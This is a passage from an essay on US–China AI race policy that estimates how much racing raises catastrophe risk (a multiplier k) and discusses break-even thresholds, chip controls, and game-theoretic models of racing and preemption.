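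Nobody has measured *k*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a race that doubles the speed of development, which halves the time researchers have to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. If that raised the risk by a third, *k* would be 1.33, the total risk would be 7.3%, and the race would barely be worthwhile. If it doubled the risk, the total would be 11%. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues allows much larger increases than these.

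The value of *k* also depends on the policy. Chip controls slow a rival without forcing American developers to hurry, so *k* could be close to 1, or even below it if the developers spent the extra time on testing. A crash programme would probably have a much higher *k*. It might also do little to reduce the autocracy's chance of leading, because the autocracy could respond with its own programme. Rendall and colleagues think that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race could create the competitor it was supposed to beat.

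Governments may race even when *k* is too high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two self-interested countries whose decision to race depends on the gap in their capabilities and on how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing. A country with a large lead can act safely. In some conditions, though, both countries race even though they expect a catastrophe, because each is more afraid of the other winning.

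*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a disaster harms every country equally, so the harm cancels out when a country compares waiting with deploying, and even an enormous disaster deters no country. The risk doesn't cancel out of the break-even calculation, because that calculation assumes that not racing makes everyone safer. A government might race whatever the value of *k* if it doubted that its own restraint would make everyone safer.

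The break-even calculation counts only accidents, not repression or war. Suppose an autocracy's lead also carried a risk of permanent tyranny that someone considered as bad as an extra 5% chance of catastrophe. The threshold would rise from 1.36 to 1.73. If the race also added a 2% chance of an equally catastrophic war, the threshold would return to 1.36. If a democracy's lead also carried a risk of tyranny, through an AI-enabled coup, and the same person considered that risk as bad as a 1% chance of catastrophe, the threshold would fall further, to 1.29.
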